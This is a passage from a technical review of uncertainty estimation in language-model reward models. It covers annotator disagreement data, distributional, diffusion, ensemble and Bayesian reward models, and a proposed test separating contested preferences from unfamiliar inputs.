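| Verbosity | how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | the style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
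| Complexity | the technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | how to treat a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | whether to attempt a task that may be impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | whether a mistake is present, or matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The two datasets differ most on safety and refusals, presumably because MultiPref includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

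These causes of disagreement call for different remedies. A chatbot can ask what an ambiguous prompt means and adapt the length of its answers to the user, but the developer has to decide whether it should refuse a dangerous request. When annotators split because some of them missed an error, their preferences don't really conflict, and a more careful annotator would settle the matter.

### Detecting contested pairs

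An ordinary reward model might still reveal contested pairs by scoring the two answers about equally. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Their measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair looks more contested to the model than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 2024 results, with the accuracy of each model at predicting individual annotators' choices, were:

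| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

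The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every vote. This is probably because the answers in contested pairs often differ sharply, like the long and short answers about necklaces, and the models have learned which kind of answer most people prefer. Small score gaps instead occur when the answers are very similar.

The researchers' regression model, trained on aggregated ratings to predict ratings on HelpSteer2, fits this explanation. Its predicted ratings for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points on contested pairs and 1.34 on the sharply contested ones.

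### Learning from graded votes

The fourth model in the table is the researchers' own design. Like the mean-and-variance model, it gives each answer a Gaussian, but it learns from graded votes. In MultiPref, annotators say whether the better answer is significantly or only slightly better, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, the researchers infer the grade from the difference between an annotator's two ratings. The model maps the difference in reward to these grades using fixed thresholds:

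- A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie.
- A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference.
- Anything larger is a significant preference.

The area of the Gaussian between a grade's two thresholds is the predicted share of annotators who would give that grade. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the recorded ones.

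The model also drops the assumption that the two scores are independent. It gives the difference a variance of

d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂

where ρ is the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant chosen on development data. The idea is that similar answers get similar scores from the same person.

The grades supply information that plain votes lack. Suppose the two answers have equal means, so annotators who choose a side split evenly. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% strong preferences, half in each direction. Because the thresholds between grades are fixed, they set the scale of the difference for each prompt, which plain votes leave undetermined. The grades do not show which answer is divisive,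 because they depend only on the combined variance.

To detect contested pairs, the researchers compute

|m₁ − m₂| − λ(d₁ + d₂)

and treat low values as a sign of disagreement. They chose λ on 500 development pairs for which they knew the votes.

The graded model did better than the original mean-and-variance model on both datasets, though on HelpSteer2 their AUROCs differed by only 0.009. With 500 test pairs, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The original model's low accuracy also suggests that it may have trained badly, since in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments the same kind of model predicted helpfulness labels as well as a standard reward model did (68.4% against 68.2%). The graded model changed the labels, the loss and the correlation together, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

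The best detector, the rating classifier, predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings for a single answer. It classes an answer as divisive if the product of the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5 is high. Its AUROC is only 0.648. If its scores for contested and uncontested pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 38% of the contested pairs would also flag 20% of the uncontested pairs. If a quarter of all pairs were contested, fewer than 40% of the pairs flagged at that threshold would be contested.

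The extra votes help less than expected because, like the vote-share loss, the Kullback–Leibler loss treats the votes on a pair separately, apart from the tie share in ρ. If the annotators of the unanimous batch described earlier had strong preferences, the model would fit their votes best with equal means and a wide spread in the difference, so its output would indicate a sharp conflict where nobody disagrees. The learned spread can therefore reflect a gap in the model's knowledge even on familiar data.

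### Drawing rewards from noise

A Gaussian has one peak, and the rating classifier is limited to five bins. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, avoid choosing a shape at all by using diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Their model, DRM, keeps an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model frozen, removes its output layer, and uses what remains to summarise the prompt and answer as a list of numbers. On top of this sits a network of about 12 million parameters, trained as follows:

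1. Take a rating r₀ from the training data and mix it with random noise ε to get √a · r₀ + √(1 − a) · ε. A value of a near 1 leaves the rating almost intact, and one near 0 leaves almost pure noise.
2. Give the network the noisy rating, the noise level and the summary of the text, and ask it to predict ε.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction.

To produce a reward, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. Suppose half the ratings of similar answers are 1 and half are 3. At first the value is all noise, so the network's best guess is the average, 2. As the noise shrinks, a value above 2 is more likely to have come from a 3, so the network moves it toward 3, and it moves values below 2 toward 1. Repeating this from 32 random starts gives 32 rewards in two clusters, one near 1 and one near 3.

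The main version learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes. A second version learned from preference pairs. Because these contain no ratings, the researchers gave the chosen and rejected answers artificial targets one point apart. The tests against human disagreement used the main version.

HelpSteer2 rates answers from 0 to 4. The ratings of an answer's helpfulness were at least two points apart for 43% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. (In MultiPref, Wang and colleagues find opposite preferences on 46% of pairs, more than the 39% of Zhang and colleagues, whose definition excludes pairs with only slight preferences.) They compared DRM's rewards with the recorded ratings of each answer using three distances. The Wasserstein distance is how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon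 divergence and the L1 distance measure how poorly the two overlap. Lower is better for all of them:

| Quality and prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: DRM | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness: same distribution for every answer | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness: single value | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness: DRM | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
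| Correctness: same distribution for every answer | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness: single value | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

DRM did best on every measure for helpfulness. For correctness, it had the lowest Wasserstein distance, but predicting the same distribution for every answer, the dataset's overall distribution of ratings, did better on the other two measures.

The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, a model that predicts each answer's average rating and puts the same spread around it every time. Such a model would estimate how good an answer is but not how much people disagree about it. It might still beat the baselines in the table, because one of them doesn't account for quality and the other has no spread. DRM's advantage may therefore come from predicting how good answers are rather than how much people disagree about them.

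The test of peaks is more relevant. Wang and colleagues call an output multi-peaked if its samples fall into separated regions of the rating scale. For helpfulness, outputs were multi-peaked for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were nearly the same (37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%).

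The outputs have more peaks where ratings split, but the signal is weak. In the combined helpfulness figures, about 45% of outputs had several peaks, but only 28% of answers had separate clusters of human ratings. Of the answers with multi-peaked outputs, 53% had ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% of all answers. Used as a yes-or-no detector of such gaps, multiple peaks give an AUROC of about 0.59, similar to the models of Zhang and colleagues, although the tasks differ. Some of the association could come from quality alone, since raters can't have disagreed much about an answer that averages 3.8 out of 4.

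The sampling settings make the peaks harder to interpret. By default, DRM multiplies the influence of the text on each noise prediction by seven, a technique called guidance. The samples come from the distribution that the network learned only when this factor is one. With a factor of one, accuracy on RewardBench v2 was 57.6%, compared with 65.6% at seven. Taking 100 denoising steps instead of 10 should follow the learned process more closely, but it lowered accuracy to 49.4%. The researchers chose the defaults to rank answers well, so the samples may not have the right shape.

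### What a few votes can confirm

None of these detectors could have reached an AUROC of 1, because the labels come from a few votes per pair, which estimate the population's split poorly. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset truly split 50–50, half split 90–10, and a detector separates the two groups perfectly. If each pair gets four votes and is labelled contested unless the votes are unanimous, 12.5% of the 50–50 pairs are labelled uncontested and 34% of the 90–10 pairs are labelled contested. The detector's AUROC is then only 0.78. This makes 0.615 look somewhat better, although Zhang and colleagues do not estimate the highest AUROC achievable on their data.

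The same applies to distances between distributions. If half of all annotators would rate an answer 1 and half would rate it 3, a model that predicts this split exactly will still be an average Wasserstein distance of 0.375 from the ratings of any four annotators. Part of DRM's distance of 0.804 is therefore unavoidable.

The result of a test also depends on whether it uses ratings or choices. For the lenient and strict annotators in the earlier example, wide distributions would be right if the test uses ratings but wrong if it uses choices. The preferences inferred from HelpSteer2's ratings can miss disagreement that choices would show, because an annotator who gives both answers a 4 counts as having no preference but might have picked one if asked to choose.

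Even when the spread of a predicted distribution matches human disagreement, it may reflect other things too. Wang and colleagues tested whether DRM's distributions could be used to identify its unreliable decisions. They measured uncertainty by estimating how often a reward drawn for the second-best answer beats one drawn for the best. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems with definite answers, setting aside the 30% of cases with the highest uncertainty raised the score from 50.8 to 57.0. People who can do the mathematics do not disagree about these answers, so the distributions that Wang and colleagues present as a picture of human disagreement also carry information about the model's own mistakes.

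### New pairs from the same source

Zhang and colleagues take their test pairs from the same dataset as their training pairs, with the same kinds of prompts and the same pool of annotators. MultiPref has 189 annotators, who each judged about 225 pairs, and both datasets recruited people fluent in English. A model can do well on these tests by learning which topics and styles divide this group. The tests don't show how wide its distributions would be on unfamiliar inputs, such as a prompt in Georgian.

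Zhang and colleagues applied their rating classifier to new prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They averaged the predicted divisiveness over answers from five leading language models and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and 8 were underspecified. They propose removing such prompts from benchmarks where a language model acts as judge, because the judge picked the complying answer every time. But nobody collected votes on these prompts, so it is unknown whether people would disagree about the answers.

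One of the three prompts ranked most divisive asks for the value of an integral in a linked picture. One language model thanked the user for the image and gave a solution, while another replied that it could not view images and asked the user to type the expression. The classifier receives only text, so it cannot be used to check whether the solution is right, but people who open the link might all agree on which response is better.

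## Ensembles and Bayesian reward models tested on unfamiliar inputs

The losses used to train most distributional reward models do not make them widen their distributions on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually try to detect such inputs by comparing the outputs of several reward models, or by calculating how much one model's weights could change while still fitting the votes.

### Why separately trained models disagree

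Suppose that in every training pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. One reward model might learn to score accuracy and another to score length, and both would fit the votes, say by giving each winning answer a probability of 0.88. On a new pair where the accurate answer is the shorter one, the first model gives that answer 0.88 and the second gives it 0.12. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit, and the entropy decomposition counts 0.47 bits of it as epistemic.

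Training makes the reward models in an ensemble agree on inputs similar to the training data, but it doesn't make them disagree on unfamiliar ones. For example, if length is much easier to learn than accuracy, all the models may learn to reward length.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models disagree more on inputs further from their training data. They pretrained T5, an early language model, five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each network five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 sampled answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time, in both summarisation and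 dialogue. Some of this disagreement would occur on familiar text too, since several of the 16 answers may be nearly as good as the best. The models' rankings also diverged further as the researchers trained a summariser to score highly on one of them.

### Full models, extra heads and Bayesian last layers

Training many complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so developers often share most of the network among an ensemble's members. In a multi-head ensemble, one language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and several small networks, called heads, each turn the embedding into a score. A middle option gives each member its own low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights throughout a shared language model. A Bayesian last layer has only one head, and the developer uses the training data to calculate how uncertain that head's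 weights are.

Preference votes don't determine each prompt's offset, so two ensemble members could agree on every preference and still score the same answer 10 points apart. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small multiple of (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))² to the loss, which pulls the average score of each training pair toward zero. *RewardUQ* does the same for its ensembles and warns that developers often overlook this step. The members can still have different offsets on unfamiliar prompts. The resulting spread in scores may help identify those prompts, but it doesn't mean that the members would rank the answers differently.

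### The variance of a linear head

A linear head computes the score as θ · z, where z is the embedding and θ is a list of weights. The Bayesian version in *RewardUQ* begins with a Gaussian belief about each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, the standard deviation of an answer's score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, and I is the identity matrix. Each pair reduces the uncertainty in the direction in which its two answers differ.

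Suppose an embedding has only two features, λ is 1, and there are 99 training pairs. The two answers in each pair differ by 1 on the first feature and are equal on the second, so H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with z = (1, 0) has u = √(1/100) = 0.1, while an answer with z = (0, 1) has u = 1 because it relies on the second feature, about which the votes give no information.

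Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of both brackets in H, which leaves their product unchanged. So u depends on which answers annotators compared but not on how they voted, and disagreement among them cannot raise it. This separates u from aleatoric uncertainty more cleanly than any of the learned variances do.

This holds for the simplified formula that *RewardUQ* takes from Das and colleagues (2025). The full version multiplies each pair's contribution by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference, so an evenly split pair counts for 0.25 and a pair with a lead of 3 counts for 0.045. With 100 pairs that differ by 1 on the same feature, u would be about 0.20 if all were evenly split and 0.43 if all had a lead of 3. The score is more certain where people disagree because the predicted preference is most sensitive to the score when that preference is near 0.5.

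The formula has a weakness because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its language, cancels from z⁺ − z⁻. Even after a million English comparisons, the weight on "the prompt is in English" would be as uncertain as the weight on "the prompt is in Georgian". Suppose the second feature in the example is of this kind, and two answers have embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 1). Each has a u of about 1, but putting their difference (1, 0) into the formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.1 for the lead of one over the other. Real embeddings don't separate prompt features from answer features this cleanly, but the uncertainty of the lead is still the safer quantity for judging a comparison.

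Even that quantity depends on the embeddings. If the language model has learned so little Georgian that it gives two Georgian answers nearly the same embedding, the difference between the embeddings is close to zero, and so is the uncertainty of the lead. The head then predicts 0.5 with high confidence, which is also the correct output for a familiar pair that divides people evenly. A multi-head ensemble has the same problem, since every head would score the two answers about equally.

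### URM and URME on multiplication problems

Lou and colleagues measure the two kinds of uncertainty with separate parts of their system. The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) learns from HelpSteer2's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. Its head outputs a Gaussian for each attribute, and the sum of the variances is the aleatoric uncertainty. URME is an ensemble of three URMs trained with different random seeds, initial head weights and batches of data, and the disagreement among them is used as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

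They tried two ways of training URM. The first maximises the likelihood of the ratings, which fits the Gaussian's width to the variation among the ratings of similar answers. The second draws a random score from the Gaussian and minimises its squared distance from the rating R. For a mean m and standard deviation d, that distance averages

(m − R)² + d²

so training always pushes d toward zero, whatever the ratings are. The spreads duly became very small. The second method still ranked answers better, with 92.9 on RewardBench against 91.7 for the first when both started from the same Skywork reward model. Lou and colleagues used the first for their work on uncertainty, so URM's best benchmark result comes from a version whose spreads carry little information about people.

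URME has two uncertainty scores. One is the largest gap between the rewards of any two members. The other is the largest variance that any single member outputs, which doesn't measure disagreement, because three identical models would score high on it if their distributions were wide. The gap may have a milder form of this problem. The paper's diagram shows each member drawing its scores from its distributions, and if the gap uses those draws, the gap between three identical models with a standard deviation of 1 would average about 1.7.

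Lou and colleagues' unfamiliar inputs were multiplications of random numbers, such as 21343 × 39414, each paired with an answer. They reasoned that these exact numbers are unlikely to appear in a language model's training data and that language models are poor at arithmetic. The familiar inputs were conversations with consistent scores from the training set, HelpSteer2. Both of URME's scores were much higher on the multiplications, and so was URM's supposedly aleatoric variance.

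The last result is hard to reconcile with the division of labour between the two models. The three multiplication answers printed in the paper are all correct, so people with a calculator would have little to disagree about. If the variance represented only differences between people, it should have stayed low. Lou and colleagues attribute the increase to the model's lack of knowledge and recommend using the variance to filter out unfamiliar data. That may well be a good use for it, but then a high variance no longer shows that people disagree.

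They computed both kinds of score on the same two groups of items but did not examine whether one measured something that the other did not. The choice of items would have made this hard, because there was no group of familiar conversations on which raters disagreed. A single score for how much an item differs from an ordinary conversation could therefore have passed every part of the test. Even text length might have been enough, because each multiplication problem is one line long.

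In a further test on about 2,000 held-out prompts, discarding answers with high uncertainty made the remaining reward comparisons more accurate, whether the researchers measured uncertainty with URM's variance or URME's gap. Either score can therefore help a developer find unreliable rewards, but the test doesn't show why those rewards are unreliable.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

Most papers on uncertain reward models try one method and measure how well a chatbot does with it. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, instead compares the uncertainty estimates of four methods directly:

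| Method | What varies | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head ensemble | Small two-layer heads on a frozen language model | 20 |
| LoRA ensemble | Adapters throughout the language model | 8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random parts of the embedding, switched off at prediction time | 20 |
| Bayesian linear head | Weights of one head, by the simplified formula above | – |

The dropout method trains a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It calculates the reward for an answer from how much more likely the trained chatbot is to give that answer than the original chatbot was.

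The researchers trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started either from general-purpose Qwen3 models or from Skywork reward models that had already learned from 26 million comparisons, and tested everything on RewardBench. Each answer gets an interval, r ± β·u, where β sets the width. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. If W is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share that it ranks correctly with confidence and CF the share that it ranks wrongly with confidence, the overall score is

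CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and is confident on 60% of its correct predictions and 30% of its wrong ones. CT is 0.48, CF is 0.06 and the score is 0.57 − 0.17 = 0.40. These intervals are useful because the model is confident twice as often when it is right. A model with the same accuracy but no uncertainty estimates, which is confident on every pair, also scores 0.40. If that second model were 90% accurate, it would score 0.62. A high score may therefore reflect accurate rankings more than informative intervals.

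To measure calibration, the researchers group predictions by their probability and compare each group's average probability with how often the predicted answer won. For the intervals, they convert the rewards into upper and lower bounds on the probability and penalise only groups whose actual frequency falls outside the bounds. This measure never penalises an interval from 0 to 1, so they also need the other score.

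The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the multi-head ensemble beat it when trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods with a frozen language model improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model, but did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods when they started from a general-purpose model. Gains diminished as models grew, because larger models were more often confident when wrong. Calibration was similar across methods, with average errors mostly below 0.10 for the predictions and 0.04 for the bounds, although the multi-head ensemble's bounds became much worse on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

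The advice to start from a reward model seems sound, because a head cannot use distinctions that the embedding lacks. But it makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. The Bayesian formula includes only the comparisons used to train the head, so it does not account for the 26 million that shaped the embeddings or the topics those 26 million left out. RewardBench differs from the training sets, but it is not a systematic test of unfamiliar inputs. Matched groups of familiar and unfamiliar prompts would show whether the intervals widen on unfamiliar prompts as they should, but the experiments do not include them.

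### Whether a reward can be random

*RewardUQ* assumes in its intervals that each answer has one fixed reward and that only the vote is random, like the toss of a biased coin (Bernoulli noise). All the aleatoric uncertainty is therefore in the votes, and uncertainty about the reward itself shrinks as votes accumulate. URM instead treats the reward as random, because people differ. If half of all raters prefer long answers about necklaces and half prefer short ones, URM's distributions would stay wide even with unlimited data, while the intervals in *RewardUQ* would shrink to the same single value for long and short answers.

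*RewardUQ* shows that Gaussian noise in the rewards only flattens the sigmoid, so a vote share alone can fit either assumption. Calling the reward variance "epistemic" is therefore a choice about how to interpret the model.

Because of this assumption, the accuracy measure also groups together two different kinds of pair. Two equal rewards always have overlapping intervals, however narrow, so a pair that the model confidently predicts to be evenly split counts as unconfident. A Georgian pair with very wide intervals also counts as unconfident. The interval widths distinguish the two cases, but the score does not reflect the difference.

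More data can shrink a reward model's uncertainty intervals even when the model's assumption is false. If votes form a cycle that no single score per answer can reproduce, every member of a large ensemble will learn the same compromise, and their agreement will suggest that nothing is left to learn. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which studies a learned simulator for a robot, separates noise in the data, uncertainty about a model's parameters and the inadequacy of the model itself. The spread of an ensemble can estimate at most the uncertainty about parameters.

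### Ten heads on one network

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) examine how much reward models trained on the same data differ. Ten such models scored the same answer to the question of who created Superman, and their scores varied widely even though the answer was correct and uncontroversial. Across the four categories of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer was usually between 3 and 14, with a median above 3. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, and a 2-point lead over another answer would raise the predicted probability of being preferred from 0.5 to 0.88.

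Banerjee and colleagues describe the ten models as independently trained, but the models differ only in their linear heads. The researchers trained one Gemma-2B reward model, froze everything except its head, attached nine more heads and trained all ten for half an epoch. This last stage changed only 20,480 weights. The heads were also trained on the same batches in the same order, because the researchers minimised the sum of the heads' losses.

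The result is therefore hard to interpret as uncertainty about preferences. For a linear head on fixed embeddings, the Bradley–Terry loss has no separate local minima. The heads probably differ because they started from different weights and training stopped early. If so, longer training would bring them together wherever the votes constrain them. The remaining differences would be in directions the votes don't constrain, which is where an ensemble should disagree.

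Banerjee and colleagues checked for arbitrary offsets. They computed the variance across heads in the score difference between the preferred and rejected answers, which offsets cannot affect, and found that it was also substantial. Differences in scale could still explain part of this variance, since a head that doubles every score also doubles the differences but keeps the same rankings. Counting how often two heads prefer different answers would show whether they differ in more than scale. The paper does not compare familiar text with unfamiliar text, so it does not establish that the disagreement is a sign of unfamiliarity.

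The same paper shows how easily the two meanings of variance can be confused. In some experiments, the researchers asked a language model to imagine a diverse population and give a range of likely ratings, with a wider range if people would disagree strongly. They then used the variance of that range in the same training formula as the variance of the ten heads.

### Errors that every member shares

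Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make, and members built on the same language model are more likely to share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by using one reward model to choose the best of several answers and scoring that answer with the others. Reward models with different pretraining gave the chosen answer much lower scores than those that shared the chooser's pretraining, and the gap remained at all three model sizes. An ensemble of separately pretrained models can therefore expose errors that an ensemble fine-tuned from one network would miss.

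Separate pretraining did not remove shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long reply that fails to respond to the user, yet every reward model in the ensemble scored it well. This is unsurprising if the models pick up a bias toward length from the votes, since changing the random seed does not correct the data. All five networks were also pretrained on the same collection of web text, so the experiment does not show how much a different source of text would help.

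*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports a later comparison, although it studied a robot. Replacing five heads on a shared network with five complete models brought the ensemble's spread about twice as close to the size of its errors, but the complete models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. When the researchers matched the parameter counts, the improvement was 1.8 times, too small for their test to confirm.

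Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem as a formula. Suppose each member's error is c + e, where c is common to all the members and e is specific to one, and the parts are independent. With J members,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(e)/J

expected disagreement = Var(e) × (J − 1)/J

With five members and both variances equal to 1, the average score has an error variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the common error rises to 9, the error variance rises to 9.2, but the expected disagreement stays at 0.8. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other statistic of the scores can reveal c. If every member scores an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and every member were right. To detect such an error, somebody has to check the answer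 by other means, such as asking people or verifying a calculation.

In one of their tests on real reward models, four members were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If all the errors are equally large, this corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56, and even an unlimited number of equally correlated members would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because the researchers measured errors against the scores of another reward model. That model's own mistakes appear in every member's measured error, where they look like shared mistakes.

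A second test avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. Choosing from 32 candidate solutions, an ensemble of five reward models picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The gain came from averaging the members' scores, which doesn't test whether disagreement between members identifies their mistakes. On that question, Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found only a weak relationship between an ensemble's estimated epistemic uncertainty and its actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained model.

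## Experiments that test for both kinds of uncertainty

Tests with known disagreement use familiar inputs, and tests on unfamiliar inputs leave out familiar pairs that people disagree about. A reward model could therefore pass both kinds of test with a single score that rises whenever a preference is hard to predict. To show whether a model distinguishes contested preferences from unfamiliar inputs, an experiment has to vary disagreement and familiarity independently.

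### Four kinds of pair

One test uses two questions, one with a right answer, such as what the capital of France is, and one that divides people, such as the question about necklaces. The reward model is given each question in English, which was in its training data, and in Georgian, which was not. A score for disagreement should then change only with the question, and a score for unfamiliarity only with the language.

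Suppose that in both languages 95% of annotators prefer the right answer about the capital, and half prefer the long answer about necklaces. The table shows the outputs to expect from three kinds of model. The first two predict the share of annotators who prefer the right answer or the long one. The two-score model outputs the predicted share of annotators in the minority and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is like that of the Bayesian linear head, which was 0.1 in a well-covered direction and 1 in an uncovered one.

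| Pair | Single score | Mixture | Two scores: disagreement | Two scores: unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, English (familiar, agreed) | 0.95 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Necklace, English (familiar, contested) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Capital, Georgian (unfamiliar, agreed) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.05 | 1 |
| Necklace, Georgian (unfamiliar, contested) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

A single-score model and a mixture have no basis for ranking the Georgian answers, so their outputs in those rows could be anything, and 0.5 is only an example. With these values, neither model distinguishes the last three rows. Halpern and colleagues aim for pairwise calibration, which constrains the mixture only in the first two rows. The single-score model's 0.5 for the English necklace pair is generous, since Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on majority labels predict a decisive preference on such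 pairs.

A real test would need hundreds of pairs of each kind, with several votes per pair in each language. Translation keeps the topic and rough length the same, so a score that only detects short prompts would fail, although it could pass Lou and colleagues' test with multiplication problems. The most important comparison is between the two middle rows, because the developer should respond to them differently and a single score cannot distinguish them.

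The two-score column is too strict in one respect, because a model that understands no Georgian cannot know whether Georgian speakers would agree. If it treats every vote share as equally likely, the entropy decomposition gives 0.72 bit of aleatoric and 0.28 bit of epistemic uncertainty for both Georgian pairs. The aleatoric score for the question about the capital therefore rises from 0.29 bit in English to 0.72 bit in Georgian, although nobody's opinion has changed. A fairer standard would ignore the disagreement score when the unfamiliarity score is high. A model could still meet the strict standard if it understood enough Georgian to recognise a question of taste but not enough to judge the answers.

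The entropy decomposition also cannot produce the last row. For a choice between two answers, its aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to at most 1 bit, so if the aleatoric part is 1 bit, the epistemic part must be 0. Passing the full test requires scores whose sum is not capped in this way.

Searches of papers published since 2025 found no reward-model study that covers all four cells, but one may exist. Most uncertain reward models, including the designs that *RewardUQ* compares, could not be tested this way because they produce only one uncertainty score.

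### Flipped labels and unfamiliar datasets

Sun and colleagues tested PURM for both kinds of uncertainty. They compared it with BRME, a multi-head model that outputs variances, and with an ensemble of five Bradley–Terry models, whose uncertainty is the standard deviation of the five rewards.

One experiment imitated inconsistent labelling by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of the training pairs and training new models on each version of the data. PURM's average uncertainty rose until about half the labels were reversed, then fell. The fall is expected, because data with 90% of the labels reversed is as consistent as data with 10% reversed, but favours the other answers. The ensemble and BRME did not show this pattern.

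PURM could produce this peak without learning anything about spread. Its uncertainty is the overlap between answers' distributions, which depends on the distance between their means, and reversing labels brings the means together. Suppose that the original labels are unanimous and every standard deviation stays at 0.5. The lead that best fits the votes, and the resulting overlap between the two answers in a pair, are then:

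| Labels reversed | Lead of the originally chosen answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | −0.93 | 0.65 |
| 90% | −2.4 | 0.06 |

The reported uncertainty also averages over answers to different prompts, but their mean rewards probably get closer together too as the labels become less informative. The uncertainty should therefore rise and fall in much the same way for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same fixed width attached to every answer.

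Sun and colleagues treat the ensemble's failure to track label noise as a weakness. In the four-cell test it would be a strength, because disagreement among models should reflect missing knowledge, not noise in the labels.

The test for unfamiliar inputs compared the chat part of RewardBench with five specialised datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's average uncertainty was 0.031 on the chat data and between 0.046 and 0.065 on the others. The ensemble and BRME each gave about the same uncertainty on all six. The ensemble failed this test, since its members should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

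PURM's result is less convincing than it looks, because PURM measures a dataset's uncertainty by the average overlap among that dataset's own answers, without comparing them with the training data. If every distribution had the same width and the means followed a bell curve, an average overlap of 0.031 would imply that the spread of the means was about 46 times that of a single distribution, and an overlap of 0.065 would imply about 22 times. Reducing the spread of the means by slightly more than half would therefore account for the difference, even if no distribution's standard deviation changed.

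The chat data is also an easy baseline. PURM picked the better answer in 96.4% of the pairs in this data, so the means of good and bad answers must usually have been well apart. Sun and colleagues did not include Chat Hard, another part of RewardBench, in this test. It also contains conversations, but the answers are harder to tell apart, and PURM was right only 50.2% of the time. If the overlap on Chat Hard turned out to be as high as on the Japanese data, the score would be measuring difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

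Even if both results are correct, the two experiments do not show that PURM separates label noise from unfamiliar text, because both results come from the same number.

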